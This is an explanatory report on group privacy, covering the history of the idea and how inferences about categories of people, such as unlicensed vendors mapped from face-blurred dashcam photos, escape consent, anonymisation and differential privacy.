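# Group privacy: why protecting individuals does not cover inferences about a category of people

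## What group privacy means and where the idea comes from

Group privacy is the idea that privacy can concern a group of people as well as an individual. In its older use, the term means the confidentiality that members of a family, club or law firm keep among themselves. Since the late 1990s, philosophers and lawyers have also used it to mean the protection of a whole class of people, such as the residents of a postcode or the carriers of a gene, against what others can infer about them from data. Privacy law developed around the individual, and the newer use addresses the gap this leaves, since information that identifies nobody can still harm many people.

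### A map without faces

Suppose a city wants to know where its unlicensed street vendors gather. A company with cameras in thousands of cars sells the city a year of street photographs, with every face and number plate blurred. An analyst in the licensing office trains a program to find food carts in the photographs, maps each detection with its hour, and removes the places for which the city has issued permits. The map now shows where and when vendors without permits set up. The office sends inspectors to those corners without knowing, or needing to know, any vendor's name.

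The case is hypothetical only in its details. Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery*, made maps of much this kind for New York from more than 25 million face-blurred dashcam photographs. The stakes for vendors there are real enough. New York police issued at least 564 criminal summonses for vending offences in the first three months of 2026, against 504 in the same months of 2025, according to Documented's *Vendors Face Criminal Summonses as NYPD Enforcement Continues Despite New Law* (2026). (City laws that aimed to end such summonses for minor offences took effect only in March, so most of that quarter came before them.)

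The map affects all the vendors, including those who never passed in front of a camera, because inspectors who come to a corner will check everyone there. But it is hard to say whose privacy is at stake. A single vendor has a weak complaint on the usual understanding of privacy, since the photographs do not show her face, the map shows a dot where she stood, and any passer-by could have seen her in the public street. The vendors taken together are also an unlikely complainant, since most of them have never met. It is uncomfortable to conclude that the map affects nobody's privacy, but any other conclusion requires explaining whose privacy it affects.

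In the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, *personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The *data subject* is the person the information relates to, who holds the legal rights over it. *De-identification* means removing or hiding whatever points to a particular person. Franchi and colleagues use the word for blocking out visual elements considered sensitive in street imagery, which in practice mostly means blurring faces.

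An *inference* is a conclusion that goes beyond what the data record. For example, no photograph in the collection shows that vendors without permits prefer a certain corner at lunchtime, but an analyst might infer it. A *group inference* is an inference about a category of people, drawn from data about some of them or about their surroundings. A *category* is any set of people who share a feature, whether or not they know of one another, such as unlicensed vendors or the owners of red cars. A *self-aware group*, such as a congregation or a trade union, is one whose members see themselves as a group or can act as one. A *group profile* is a set of features that someone attributes to a category and uses to judge or treat its members. The European research network FIDIS defines it more technically, as a set of correlated data that identify and represent a group, category or cluster. "Vendors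 without permits work this corner between eleven and two" could be one line of a group profile. It relates to no particular vendor, so terms that refer to individual data subjects are not enough to describe it fully.

### From the huddle to the database

The idea that people might hold privacy as a group is older than the analysis of large datasets. Li (2017), in a *Book review* of the later literature, found it in scholarship from the 1960s and 1970s by Alan Westin and especially Edward Bloustein, an American legal scholar who published *Individual and Group Privacy* in 1978.

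Bloustein was concerned with what people confide in each other, and little with data. Since 1890 American lawyers had described privacy as a right to be let alone, which suits a person who withdraws from others. But spouses confide in each other, as do clients and their lawyers, and the players of an American football team huddle before each play. All of them give up some individual privacy and rely on the others to keep what they hear within the group. Bloustein called the corresponding claim a "right to huddle". Group confidences had often been misused in the Nixon era, and he warned that it would be disastrous if the public overreacted and neglected a principle that a working social structure needs.

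Bloustein held that this right belongs to individuals. Helm (2016), in *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*, quotes his definition, in which group privacy "is an attribute of individuals in association with another within a group" and not an attribute of the group itself. Helm considers the concept dated because it treats group privacy as an add-on to individual privacy. A plainer problem is that it does not help with the map, because the vendors never huddled. Bloustein's right would protect a closed meeting where a vendors' association discussed which corners to avoid, but the analyst in the licensing office has broken no confidence and overheard nothing.

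The Dutch ethicist Anton Vedder found the newer problem in health insurers' files. Vedder (1997), in *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy*, described how the Dutch government was partly privatising the bodies that ran social health insurance for about 60 per cent of the population. These bodies now bore some of the financial risk, and they could found or ally with private companies that sold supplementary, life and disability insurance. The bodies and the companies shared most of their staff. Their files recorded each insured person's address, income, employer, number of children and medical care.

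Privacy law forbade the insurers to use these records for marketing and sales while the records identified people. But they could strip out the names, sort the records by postcode or street, add information from elsewhere and compute the health prospects of each place. An insurer could then send attractive offers to "the residents of this street" where people were healthy. It could also turn down an applicant for life insurance, without giving a reason, because people in the applicant's postcode were unhealthy. Vedder knew of no insurer that had yet refused people this way. He worried that the legal safeguards stopped applying once the data were anonymous, even though people in the postcode would feel the consequences without knowing the cause.

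Such a profile can also be *non-distributive*, meaning that it holds for the category on average but not for every member. A profile that is true of a postcode may then be false of an applicant who lives there. Vedder (2018), in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, later illustrated this with people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. Suppose an analysis finds that these people have a raised risk of a fatal disease. Mary, who has the car and the dog, is now classed as high risk, although she may be in excellent health, and she may no longer be classed that way if she sells the car.

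Vedder coined the term "categorial privacy" for what the postcode profile infringes. The 1997 definition covers information that meets two conditions. The information originally came from the personal sphere of individuals but, after statistical processing, carries identifiers of groups instead of persons. Disclosing it is also apt to have the same kind of bad consequences for the group's members as disclosing personal information would have for one person. In *KDD*, an article on knowledge discovery in databases (computer searches for patterns in large stores of records), Vedder (1999) changed the term to "categorical privacy" and named the wider trend the "deindividualization of the person", a tendency to judge and treat people by the characteristics of a group instead of by their own characteristics and merits.

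Vedder wanted to protect individuals, even though he wrote about groups. He considered but rejected the label "collective privacy" because people who share a postcode profile mostly do not know they share it, owe each other no loyalty and cannot make decisions together.

The 1997 definition fits insurance files better than street photographs, because medical bills clearly come from the personal sphere, while a food cart on a public corner hardly belongs there. Vedder's later position is wider. By 2018 he held that such an analysis can affect people in questionable ways even if neither its input nor its output is about human beings, which would cover a picture of an empty cart. He also had doubts about treating the problem as one of privacy. Although he had introduced a new kind of privacy himself, his 1999 article ends by suggesting that debates on information technology might do better with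 some principles other than privacy rules.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2014) raised the matter again in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, this time for anonymised data released to the public. He argued that the users of such data, friendly or hostile, mostly care about types, not tokens. A token is a particular thing, such as Alice. A type is a kind to which she belongs, such as people who regularly go to the local mosque, or people who have been to a hospital licensed to carry out abortions. Someone who wants to harm the worshippers at a mosque does not need Alice's name. European law defined the data subject as an identified or identifiable person, and Floridi thought this approach rested on the fallacy that protecting each member separately is enough to protect the group. He compared most people to sardines, which have to be protected as a shoal because people fish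 for the shoal and not for any particular sardine.

Vedder could have agreed with that much, but Floridi also held that privacy can be a right of the group itself, just as self-determination is a right of a nation. The sardine analogy does not show this, because one may protect a shoal only for the sake of the fish in it.

A conversation in the same year between Floridi and Linnet Taylor, a researcher in data ethics, led to a workshop in Amsterdam and then to an edited volume, *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017). The book's central question is whether, and how, one can move from "their" privacy to "its" privacy. "Their" privacy is the collection of the privacy each member enjoys, as a set may be blue because everything in it is blue. "Its" privacy is a property of the group as a whole, as a pile of light things can be heavy.

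Taylor and colleagues argued that an analyst creates a group by choosing a property, which determines who belongs. On a bus, looking for children who need an accompanying adult picks out one group of passengers, and looking for pensioners entitled to a discount picks out another. This answers the objection that groups are too fluid to have properties such as privacy, since the passengers on a bus change at every stop. On this view, people who use data to sort others create the group whose privacy they may infringe, and they can infringe it even if no member ever hears of it.

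The argument explains well how there can be a privacy problem without a self-aware group. It is less clear whether the argument supports treating the privacy as the group's ("its") rather than the members' ("their"). It seems strange to say that a group can own anything if it exists only because an analyst chose a property, and the editors reported that their contributors did not agree on what kind of group they were discussing.

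In her own chapter, Taylor showed how loosely such groups form. A city project in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, exposed people in busy nightlife streets to scents, lights and colours meant to alter their behaviour. Anyone who went out in the centre at night became part of the group, though the project singled out no individual. The chapter deals mostly with poorer countries, where analysts use mobile phone records to follow the movements of whole populations, and Taylor warned that a person may be able to hide in a crowd while the crowd itself remains visible.

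The editors' conclusion lists four interests that a group might want protected. The first is the interest in not suffering discrimination. The second is the interest of minorities in keeping up their own language and customs. The third, which the editors called constitutive, belongs to groups that could not exist without secrecy, such as a sect that meets behind closed doors or Bloustein's huddle. The fourth, which they called the discontinuing interest, is an interest in not being a group at all, because somebody has sorted people together without their knowledge and against their will. Only this one has no counterpart in Bloustein. It also comes closest to the vendors' situation, since most of them would presumably prefer that the city had never mapped them as a class.

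### Confidentiality and inference

By 2020, the phrase "group privacy" was used for both a football huddle and a Dutch postcode. That year, Loi and Christen proposed that it stands for two concepts, and that arguments for one do not apply to the other. Franchi and colleagues adopted this distinction in their work on street images.

One kind of group privacy, called "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas" privacy, is confidentiality within a group. A group has it if all the members know certain facts about one another that no outsider knows. For example, four friends from Chicago celebrate in Las Vegas before one of them marries, and each tells the others a secret that nobody else knows. A weaker and more common version requires only that nobody in a particular opposing group knows the facts. A football huddle stays private in this weaker sense even if television viewers listen in, as long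 as the other team does not find out in time. Confidentiality of this kind is a property of the group in a strict sense, because a secret that four people share is no longer private to any one of them.

Loi and Christen define the inferential privacy of a person or group as a measure of the valid inferences about its sensitive features that *cannot* be made from the available data about it. Smokers are the standard example. Once researchers had established that smoking causes cancer, an insurer could infer a raised risk for any smoker and charge more, even if no researcher had ever examined that smoker. A feature is sensitive if most members of a given society at a given time would rather keep it from general knowledge, or if the particular person or group does not want others to learn it. A feature may also be a probabilistic tendency, such as smokers being more likely to fall ill.

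Under this definition, inferential privacy comes in degrees, and it can shrink without any leak or breach when somebody learns something general. But because the definition covers only "valid" inferences, a false conclusion about a category does not reduce its inferential privacy, even though it can still affect people, as when an inspector with a mistaken map turns up at somebody's cart.

The two concepts of privacy do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of group. A congregation can keep its members' confidences and also be the object of inferences about where and when they pray, and a category can become a self-aware group once its members discover what they have in common. The vendors' case is about inference. Each photograph shows only what a passer-by might have seen, but together they reveal the timetable of an entire trade across a city, which no passer-by could have seen. The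 rest of this report concerns inferential privacy. Whether a right to it exists, and whether that right belongs to the group or only to its members, is a separate dispute.

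## How data about some people become conclusions about a whole category

A group inference takes five steps. An analyst chooses a feature, collects data on some people or places, learns a pattern from those data, applies the pattern to everyone who has the feature, and acts on the result or gives it to someone who will. Commercial profiling follows a similar course. FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices* describes an industry standard that begins with a project's purpose and ends with deployment, though analysts often have to return to an earlier stage when a result is unsatisfactory. Because the pattern is applied to everyone who has the feature, the result can affect people who supplied none of the data.

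### From a feature to an inspector's visit

An analyst chooses a feature to suit a purpose, and that choice sets the rule for who can end up in the category, even though the analyst may not hold any data yet. When Franchi and colleagues wanted to find food delivery workers in their New York photographs, they used a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. The model did badly with terms such as "Uber Eats driver", so they asked instead whether an image showed a bike rider with a box on their back. This rule is workable, but it picks out a slightly different set of people, because it leaves out a courier who carries meals in a basket and includes a student who cycles home with a box on their back.

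Collected data leaves out whatever nobody recorded and covers the rest unevenly. In *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) used similar photographs from 2020 to estimate where New York's police cars were. Their first batch of nearly four million images included none from Queens, the Bronx or Staten Island, and too many from Thursday nights. They based their main comparison on a later, much more even batch, but warned that dashcams would still miss the police at a protest if cars could not drive near it. Someone whose street no camera passed is not in the data, but an analyst may still draw conclusions about her from the adjacent streets.

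An analyst needs examples to learn a pattern. To find examples of food trucks, Franchi and colleagues asked the vision-language model whether each of 500,000 randomly chosen photographs showed one, and human annotators checked the photographs it marked "yes". They then used labelled images to train a smaller, faster detector. The labelling took 4 hours and the training took 44. The detector could recognise food trucks that were not in the examples.

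Patterns found in some people can be applied to others in the same way. In the volume by Taylor and colleagues, Taylor describes how analysts can survey some of the people in a mobile phone dataset and use the answers to infer the characteristics of people who were not surveyed. She quotes the director of Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative, who said in 2012 that phone companies could predict a user's gender with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. One company in Indonesia had told him that it could infer users' religion from how they used their phones. Such patterns are often only correlations because, as FIDIS points out, the users of profiles mostly want to predict behaviour and care little about what causes it.

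Attaching a pattern to a category extends it to cases nobody has examined. Franchi and colleagues ran their detector over the whole collection in 36 hours, and it flagged 196,183 photographs as showing food trucks. A licensing office would go further. It would use the photographs to draw conclusions about particular corners and hours, then apply what it concluded about a corner last year to whoever stands there tomorrow.

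This step requires only some way to recognise the feature, and the feature may look trivial. Vedder (1998), in *Het einde van de individualiteit?* ("The end of individuality?"), imagined an insurer that finds a link between the vehicles people own and their health prospects, and then asks applicants for life insurance only what type of car they have. Applicants could hardly guess that the question is about their health. The insurer still uses their answer to place them in a category, even if they have refused every health survey they were sent.

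Acting on the conclusion requires a judgment about how serious each kind of mistake is, which the data do not contain. In the United Kingdom, failing to disclose a suspicion of money laundering has been punishable by imprisonment since 2002. FIDIS observes that this gives banks an incentive to report too many transactions. A bank using the same profile under a milder law would presumably report fewer customers.

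Action based on conclusions about a group may also be welcome. Taylor and colleagues describe how, after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used phone records to track people leaving the capital so that cholera prevention efforts could be directed to the places they went. Those efforts could also help someone who had fled without a phone.

Acting on a conclusion also produces new data. In their police study, Franchi and colleagues describe a model by Lum and Isaac in which police make more arrests wherever more of them patrol. A program trained on those arrests then rates the heavily patrolled areas as riskier than they are and recommends sending even more police. The conclusion applied to residents of those areas therefore partly reflects where police patrolled before.

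### Choosing the feature creates the group

Taylor and colleagues use the example of passengers on a bus to argue that an analyst creates a group by choosing a feature. They make the same point with geometry, where asking for right-angled quadrilaterals yields a smaller set of figures than asking for all quadrilaterals.

Floridi's chapter in the same volume makes the argument more exact. Any *n* people can form 2<sup>*n*</sup> groups, counting the empty group and the group of everyone. Alice, Bob and Carol can form eight, and twenty bus passengers can form more than a million. No group stands out until someone has a reason to look for one. Grouping by gender puts Alice and Carol together, but grouping by a rare disease might put Bob with Carol. Floridi calls the features one attends to a "level of abstraction", and says that the purpose comes first, then the level of abstraction, then the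 group. One of his examples is an American lawsuit over clothes dryers that could catch fire. The settlement was open to people who had bought certain models between 2002 and 2011, and it is hard to see what else would have made them a group.

Choosing a feature determines who is in a category, but not what else is true of them. An insurer can group people who own red cars, for example, but grouping them does not make them ill. Floridi accepts this point, since he holds that groups are designed within real-world constraints, rather than invented or discovered.

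Analysts can also let software sort photographs into clusters of similar images and only then look at what each cluster has in common. Franchi and colleagues list this among the ways to find groups in street imagery, with "colorful trucks" as a possible label. Analysts don't need to decide in advance whom to look for, but they still choose what to measure and which clusters to name. These choices single out a group less deliberately than a search for children or pensioners on a bus.

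Self-aware groups are a harder case for the editors. A congregation, for example, met and prayed together long before anyone mapped it. The editors reply that even an ethnic group depends on the choice of a property, and that familiar groups seem given only because the choice is so intuitive. That may be right as metaphysics, but it surely matters to the worshippers that they chose the property themselves, and Floridi allows that some groups determine their own nature in this way. An analyst who maps such a congregation does not create it, and the congregation could object to the map.

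### When an average is applied to each member

Once a category exists, someone attributes a property to it. Vedder compares the resulting group profile to a sentence, in which the subject picks out some people and the predicate gives a property of them. One of his invented examples is the staff of a supermarket. "The staff received a bonus of 250 guilders last year" is a *distributive* profile, because it is true of every member and can be checked for one cashier without looking at the others. "The staff run a raised risk of lung disease" is *non-distributive*, because it compares the staff as a group with other people, and a particular cashier may have healthy lungs. If she leaves the job, it will still be true that she received the bonus, but nobody will have a reason to judge her by her former colleagues' risk.

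A profile that states a probability can still be distributive. In his part of the FIDIS inventory, Vedder calls a profile distributive if every member of the group has a 30 per cent chance of dying before the age of 30, and non-distributive if 30 per cent is only the group's average. In the second case, half the members might have a 10 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent, so that no member has a 30 per cent chance.

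The wording of a profile often makes it hard to tell which kind it is. "The breadwinners in this postcode earn more than those in the next" could mean that each of them earns more than anyone in the next postcode, or only that they earn more in total. Vedder thought that the only way to find out was usually to examine the group's members, which is the work a profile is supposed to save.

Mireille Hildebrandt, in her chapter of *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, holds that most group profiles are non-distributive, meaning that the members do not all share the attributes that define the group. She suggests that such a profile describes an abstract person who need not match anybody in particular. Vedder draws the distinction slightly differently, by asking whether a property of the group is true of each member. An analyst can be wrong about what a member is like, as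 with the healthy applicant who does live in an unhealthy postcode, or about who is a member, as with the student cycling home with a box who is not a delivery worker.

Hildebrandt also distinguishes constructing a profile from applying it, and most of the trouble with averages begins when a profile is applied. Suppose that 12 per cent of the people in one postcode will make a large insurance claim, against 8 per cent elsewhere. An insurer that refuses everyone in the postcode is acting on a true profile, but 88 of every 100 people it refuses would never have made such a claim. Vedder called their misfortune brute bad luck, and the good fortune of sick people in healthy postcodes dumb luck. He feared that the unlucky would outnumber the lucky. Applicants who pass the first selection often face an individual check that can still exclude them, while those who fail it are rejected without one.

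The insurer could answer that nobody knows in advance who will fall ill, and that the average is the best estimate for a stranger. This is a fair reply unless the insurer already has better information about the applicant or could easily get it, for example by asking her.

Vedder raised a related objection to his own argument, that generalising about groups is nothing new. Insurers had long based some premiums on burglary rates in regions of three or four provinces, and nobody had minded. He replied that profiles had become easier to make and more accurate, drew on more kinds of data, and could now cover a single postcode area. Greater accuracy is an odd complaint if the problem is misjudging people, since a more accurate profile should misjudge fewer of them.

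*The Epistemology of Non-distributive Profiles*, a journal article on the same distinction, offers a way out of this difficulty by treating misclassification as less central than the usual diagnosis does. It emphasizes asymmetries of information, interest and perspective between the profiler and the person profiled, which leave that person in a worse position to know things. An applicant who does not know that her postcode affected an insurer's decision to refuse her cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake, even if the insurer was right about her.

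### A detector that is wrong about half the time

An average can be informative about a place even when it misleads about a person. As an invented example, suppose a detector finds 50 per cent of the images that show a street vendor and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the images that do not. A city runs it on a million photographs, of which 1 per cent show a vendor. The detector correctly flags 5,000 of the 10,000 images with vendors and wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 990,000, so about half of its 9,950 flags are right.

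For example, two streets might have 10,000 photographs each. A vendor appears in 4 per cent of the busy street's images and 0.5 per cent of the quiet street's.

| | Whole city | Busy street | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Images showing a vendor | 10,000 | 400 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 5,000 | 200 | 25 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 48 | about 50 |
| All flags | 9,950 | 248 | about 75 |
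| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 81% | 33% |

One flag from this detector is not enough to justify fining a person. But an office deciding where to send its inspectors can compare the 248 flags on the busy street with the 75 on the other, and it will choose the right street. It will do so even though the flags understate the difference, since vendors appear eight times as often on the busy street and flags only about three times as often.

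The reason is easy to see in a formula. Let *p* be the share of images on a street that show a vendor, *r* the share of those that the detector finds, and *a* the share of other images that it flags by mistake. The share of all images that it flags is then

*rp* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (*r* − *a*)*p*.

If *r* and *a* are the same on every street, and *r* is larger than *a*, a street with more vendors will have more flags, apart from chance variation. An analyst who knows both rates can also calculate the true share from the flags. For the busy street, it is (0.0248 − 0.005) / 0.495 = 0.04.

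The ranking of the two streets depends on the false alarms being spread evenly. Suppose the quiet street has a depot, and the detector mistakes parked delivery vans for food carts, wrongly flagging 2.5 per cent of the images there. It now raises about 249 false alarms on the quiet street, or about 274 flags in all with the 25 correct ones, and the inspectors go to the wrong street. More photographs would not help, because they reduce only chance error, and the detector would still mistake the vans for carts. Missed vendors affect the ranking less in this example. The share of vendors that the detector finds on the busy street would have to fall from 50 per cent to below 7 per cent before the quiet street overtook it.

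In the police study by Franchi and colleagues, a detector flagged 233,596 of 24.8 million images, a little under 1 per cent, as showing police vehicles. To estimate how often police vehicles were visible in each area, the researchers multiplied the share of images flagged by the detector's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right, and added an allowance for vehicles it missed. They estimated that police vehicles were visible almost 20 times as often in the most heavily policed neighbourhood as in the least policed.

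They wrote that the procedure would be invalid if these error rates varied between areas, and used separate images to check for bias between demographic groups. But precision can vary between areas even when false alarms are evenly spread. In the vendor example, false alarms are spread evenly across both streets, yet precision is 81 per cent on one and 33 per cent on the other. Applying the citywide figures to both streets would give estimates of about 1.7 and 0.9 per cent, when the true shares are 4 and 0.5 per cent. The busy street would still have the higher estimate, but the difference would appear to be about twofold instead of eightfold.

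People can check flagged images by hand, which removes many false alarms but does not find the images that the detector missed. *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) estimated the density of surveillance cameras in several cities from street-view images, and three annotators independently labelled every image that the detector had flagged. The final figures still depended on an estimate of how many cameras the detector had missed, and an error in that estimate would bias them.

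## Why consent and anonymisation leave group inferences intact

Most privacy rules rely on consent, which lets people refuse to supply their data, and anonymisation, which removes names before the data is analysed or published. Both concern the link between a person and her own record, which a group inference does not need. An analyst can learn a pattern about people who share a feature from those who agreed, or from records without names, and then apply it to everyone who has that feature.

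### Refusing when others agree

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, called the problem with consent the "tyranny of the minority". A few people disclose something about themselves, and a company learns which easily observed traits are associated with it. The company can then infer the same thing about anyone else with those traits, so the few who agreed have in effect decided for everybody.

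The American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A small number had revealed this by signing up to the company's baby shower registry. Analysts worked out what was distinctive about these women's shopping and searched other customers' records for the same habits. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, lists unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins among the products involved. A customer who stayed off the registry to keep her pregnancy private gained little, because Target could still infer it from her purchases.

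Barocas and Nissenbaum add that a refusal is worth less the closer the consenting people come to being a representative sample. Elementary statistics shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that a share *p* of a large population has some trait, and that *n* people chosen at random reveal whether they have it. In about 95 of every 100 such samples, the share found in the sample will lie within

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

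of the true share. If *p* is one half and *n* is 1,000, this margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. In a city of a million people, 1,000 representative volunteers therefore fix the rate to within about 3 points, whatever the other 999,000 refuse. If one volunteer drops out, the margin grows from 3.099 to 3.101 points. If half of them drop out, it is still only 4.4.

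Refusals matter more in small categories, because a conclusion about one postcode requires data from that postcode or from places like it. If only 20 of the volunteers live there, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and a few more refusals could leave the analyst with too little data to conclude much.

Real volunteers are rarely a random sample. Suppose half the city has the trait, but people who have it volunteer half as often as people who do not. Only a third of the volunteers would then have it. The formula gives a margin of about 3 points around 33 per cent, which excludes the true figure of 50. Recruiting 100,000 volunteers in the same way would narrow the margin to 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be about 33 per cent. Refusals can therefore mislead an analyst if people refuse because they have the trait, but otherwise they only make the estimate slightly less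 precise.

This is still poor protection. An analyst who knows how much less often people with the trait volunteer can give their answers more weight. Otherwise, the analyst will apply the wrong rate to everyone, including those who refused. A sample can also still show a link between two traits when it gets their rates wrong. Target's registry users were surely not typical of its customers, but the company only had to learn what pregnant customers buy, not how many there were.

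Solove argues that even people who consent to data collection may not know what they are revealing. Most privacy laws require a company to list the data it collects, so that people can decide whether to accept. Shoppers at Target thought they were revealing only that they bought lotion, but they were also revealing facts about their health. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred attributes such as religion, income, health and sexual orientation, and he concludes that the idea of individual control has become a "farce". Someone who reads the notice and shares nothing does keep her own record from the company, so "farce" may be too strong in her case. But it is hard to see what control she has over a pattern that the company learns from other people's records, since nobody asks her about those.

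### What a neighbour's data are worth

Economists call this kind of problem an *externality*, a harm that a transaction does to someone who takes no part in it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Too Much Data* that externalities make personal data too cheap and lead people to share too much of it.

They begin with a platform that has two users. Each user's data is a number, and the two numbers are correlated, so that the platform can partly guess one from the other. They measure *leaked information* about a user by how much the data reduce the platform's average squared error when it estimates her number. If the numbers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*, and the platform learns one of them exactly, its uncertainty about the other (the variance) falls to

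1 − *ρ*²

of what it was. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75 per cent of the uncertainty, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 per cent, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves 2 per cent. The second user has meanwhile done nothing.

The platform now offers to buy the users' data. It values a unit of leaked information at 1, and the first user values his privacy at only one half, so he sells. If the correlation is close to 1, his data already reveal nearly everything about the second user, so she has little left to protect and will accept a price close to zero. But her data also reveal his, so he cannot charge much either, and the platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing. In this example the price is near zero however much the second user values her privacy, although economists had often taken people's willingness to give data away as evidence that they do not value privacy much.

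Whether anything has gone wrong depends on that value. If the second user values her privacy at less than 1, the platform gains more than she loses and the outcome is efficient, though she might dispute who should get the gains. If she values it far more highly, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The problem is therefore worst when people with little to hide resemble people with a lot to hide, as could easily happen with street vendors. A vendor with a permit risks little by sharing his location with a payment app, but his movements may help to show where vendors without permits are likely to stand.

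Acemoglu and colleagues work with individuals, but their formula can be extended to a category. Suppose that any two members have the same correlation *ρ*, and that the platform learns the exact numbers of *m* members but not of one further member. Her remaining uncertainty is then

1 − *mρ*² / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

which approaches 1 − *ρ* as *m* grows. With a correlation of 0.5, one other member's data leave 75 per cent of the uncertainty about her, ten members' data leave about 55 per cent, and a million members' data leave 50 per cent. The others' data eventually reveal everything that she has in common with them. They never reveal the rest, which is why an average can be very precise for a category and still be wrong about a particular member.

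Competition between platforms does not solve the problem in this model and can make it worse. Under some conditions, shutting down the data market would increase total welfare. The paper also proposes a less drastic remedy, in which a mediator transforms each person's data before the platform receives them, so that the data no longer correlate with anyone else's. Unlike anonymisation, this hides information about other people rather than about the person who shares the data. It would block many group inferences, but it would also hinder medical researchers, who want to know what the members of a category have in common.

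### What a phone gives away about other people

A recent experiment gives an idea of how far one person's consent can reach. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See, which 465 people in the United States installed on their own phones. The participants gave it access to their photos, contacts, calendar and location, which social media apps commonly request. The app uploaded at most ten photos and 5,000 contacts from each phone. The system then used two openly available language models to look for sensitive facts and chose five inferences to show each participant.

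The participants rated 49 per cent of the inferences as accurate and another 17 per cent as somewhat accurate. Both models date from 2024, so a company using current ones would probably do better, and it could also use far more than ten photos. However, the researchers relied on the participants' own judgment of accuracy, and about half of the eligible people they recruited did not agree to take part.

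Many inferences concerned people other than the phone's owner. About 24 per cent concerned "the user or someone close to them", 10 per cent mentioned family or a relationship, and 2 per cent mentioned a child, with some overlap. One participant learned that the system had linked them or someone close to them to a child with a genetic condition. In another case, the system took a calendar entry containing a name and the word "ultrasound" as a sign of pregnancy. A participant whose phone data led to an inference about recovery from substance abuse objected that it should not be obvious who in their life was in recovery.

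The hedged phrase "you or someone close to you" does not by itself expose any particular friend. But the app also received the names in each participant's contacts, at least 30 per phone, and some inferences named friends or relatives. Only the participants, not the people in their contacts, had read a description of the study and agreed to it.

Most of these are inferences about individuals, so the experiment is not direct evidence about categories. But the models also used group profiles to reach them. In one case, a model concluded from a neighbourhood's voting history that a resident leaned liberal, and it guessed at the resident's involvement in the LGBTQ+ community partly from the neighbourhood's reputation for diversity. Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the inaccuracies participants reported. Radway and colleagues explain that the system might assume a person has a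 high income because average earnings in the area are high. An insurer makes the same mistake about a healthy applicant in an unhealthy postcode.

After seeing what the app could infer, 52 per cent of participants said they would handle app permissions differently. Radway and colleagues recommend that phones warn users about possible inferences when an app asks for access. Such a warning might help the phone's owner, and perhaps her friends if she becomes more careful with their details. It would not affect her friends' phones, which probably store her name and picture too.

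### What differential privacy promises

Removing names often does less to prevent group inferences than refusing consent does, because the analyst keeps everybody's data. If the records cover all 10,000 residents of a district, the analyst can compute the exact rate of a disease without knowing who any of them are. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a company, like Vedder's insurers, can estimate who is likely to be ill without matching anonymous medical files to people. Analysts can also draw group inferences from street photographs with blurred faces.

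Removing names also often fails to protect individuals. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) describe how someone found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" files with the public voter list. Publishing only totals is not safe either. Suppose a hospital publishes how many people in its database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two totals reveals whether X has the trait.

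*Differential privacy* is a mathematical answer to such attacks. A procedure *M* takes a dataset, uses some randomness and returns a result. It is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The number *ε*, which practitioners call the privacy budget, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. At *ε* = 0.1, no result is more than about 1.11 times as likely with the record as without it. At *ε* = 1, the factor is about 2.72. This limit holds whatever an outsider already knows, so matching the results with a list of voters does not weaken it.

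Dwork and Roth illustrate what the definition leaves out with a smoker whose insurer charges him more after a study links smoking to cancer. He is worse off, and the insurer knows more about him than before. But the study would have reached the same conclusion, and affected him in the same way, without his record, so in their view his information has not leaked. Dwork (2011) had already made this point with a parable about a smoker harmed by a finding, adding that the same finding might also help her by leading her to quit.

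In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. This more ambitious goal would have covered the smoker, but Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet it. For example, someone who knows that a woman earns twice the average of her trade learns her income as soon as a survey reports the average, even if she never took part. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the 2020 US census, makes a related objection that comparing what people know before and after a release counts anything anyone learns as a privacy violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

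Differential privacy avoids this problem by comparing two cases in which the study takes place, one with a person's record and one without it. It was designed to allow general conclusions, which include inferences about groups.

### How little the noise hides

Protecting individuals can have little effect on a statistic about a large category. Suppose that 2,300 of the 10,000 adults in a district work without a permit, and an agency wants to publish that count. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. At *ε* = 1, the noise is typically about 1.4 people, which shifts the published rate by about 0.014 percentage points, for example from 23.00 to 23.01 per cent.

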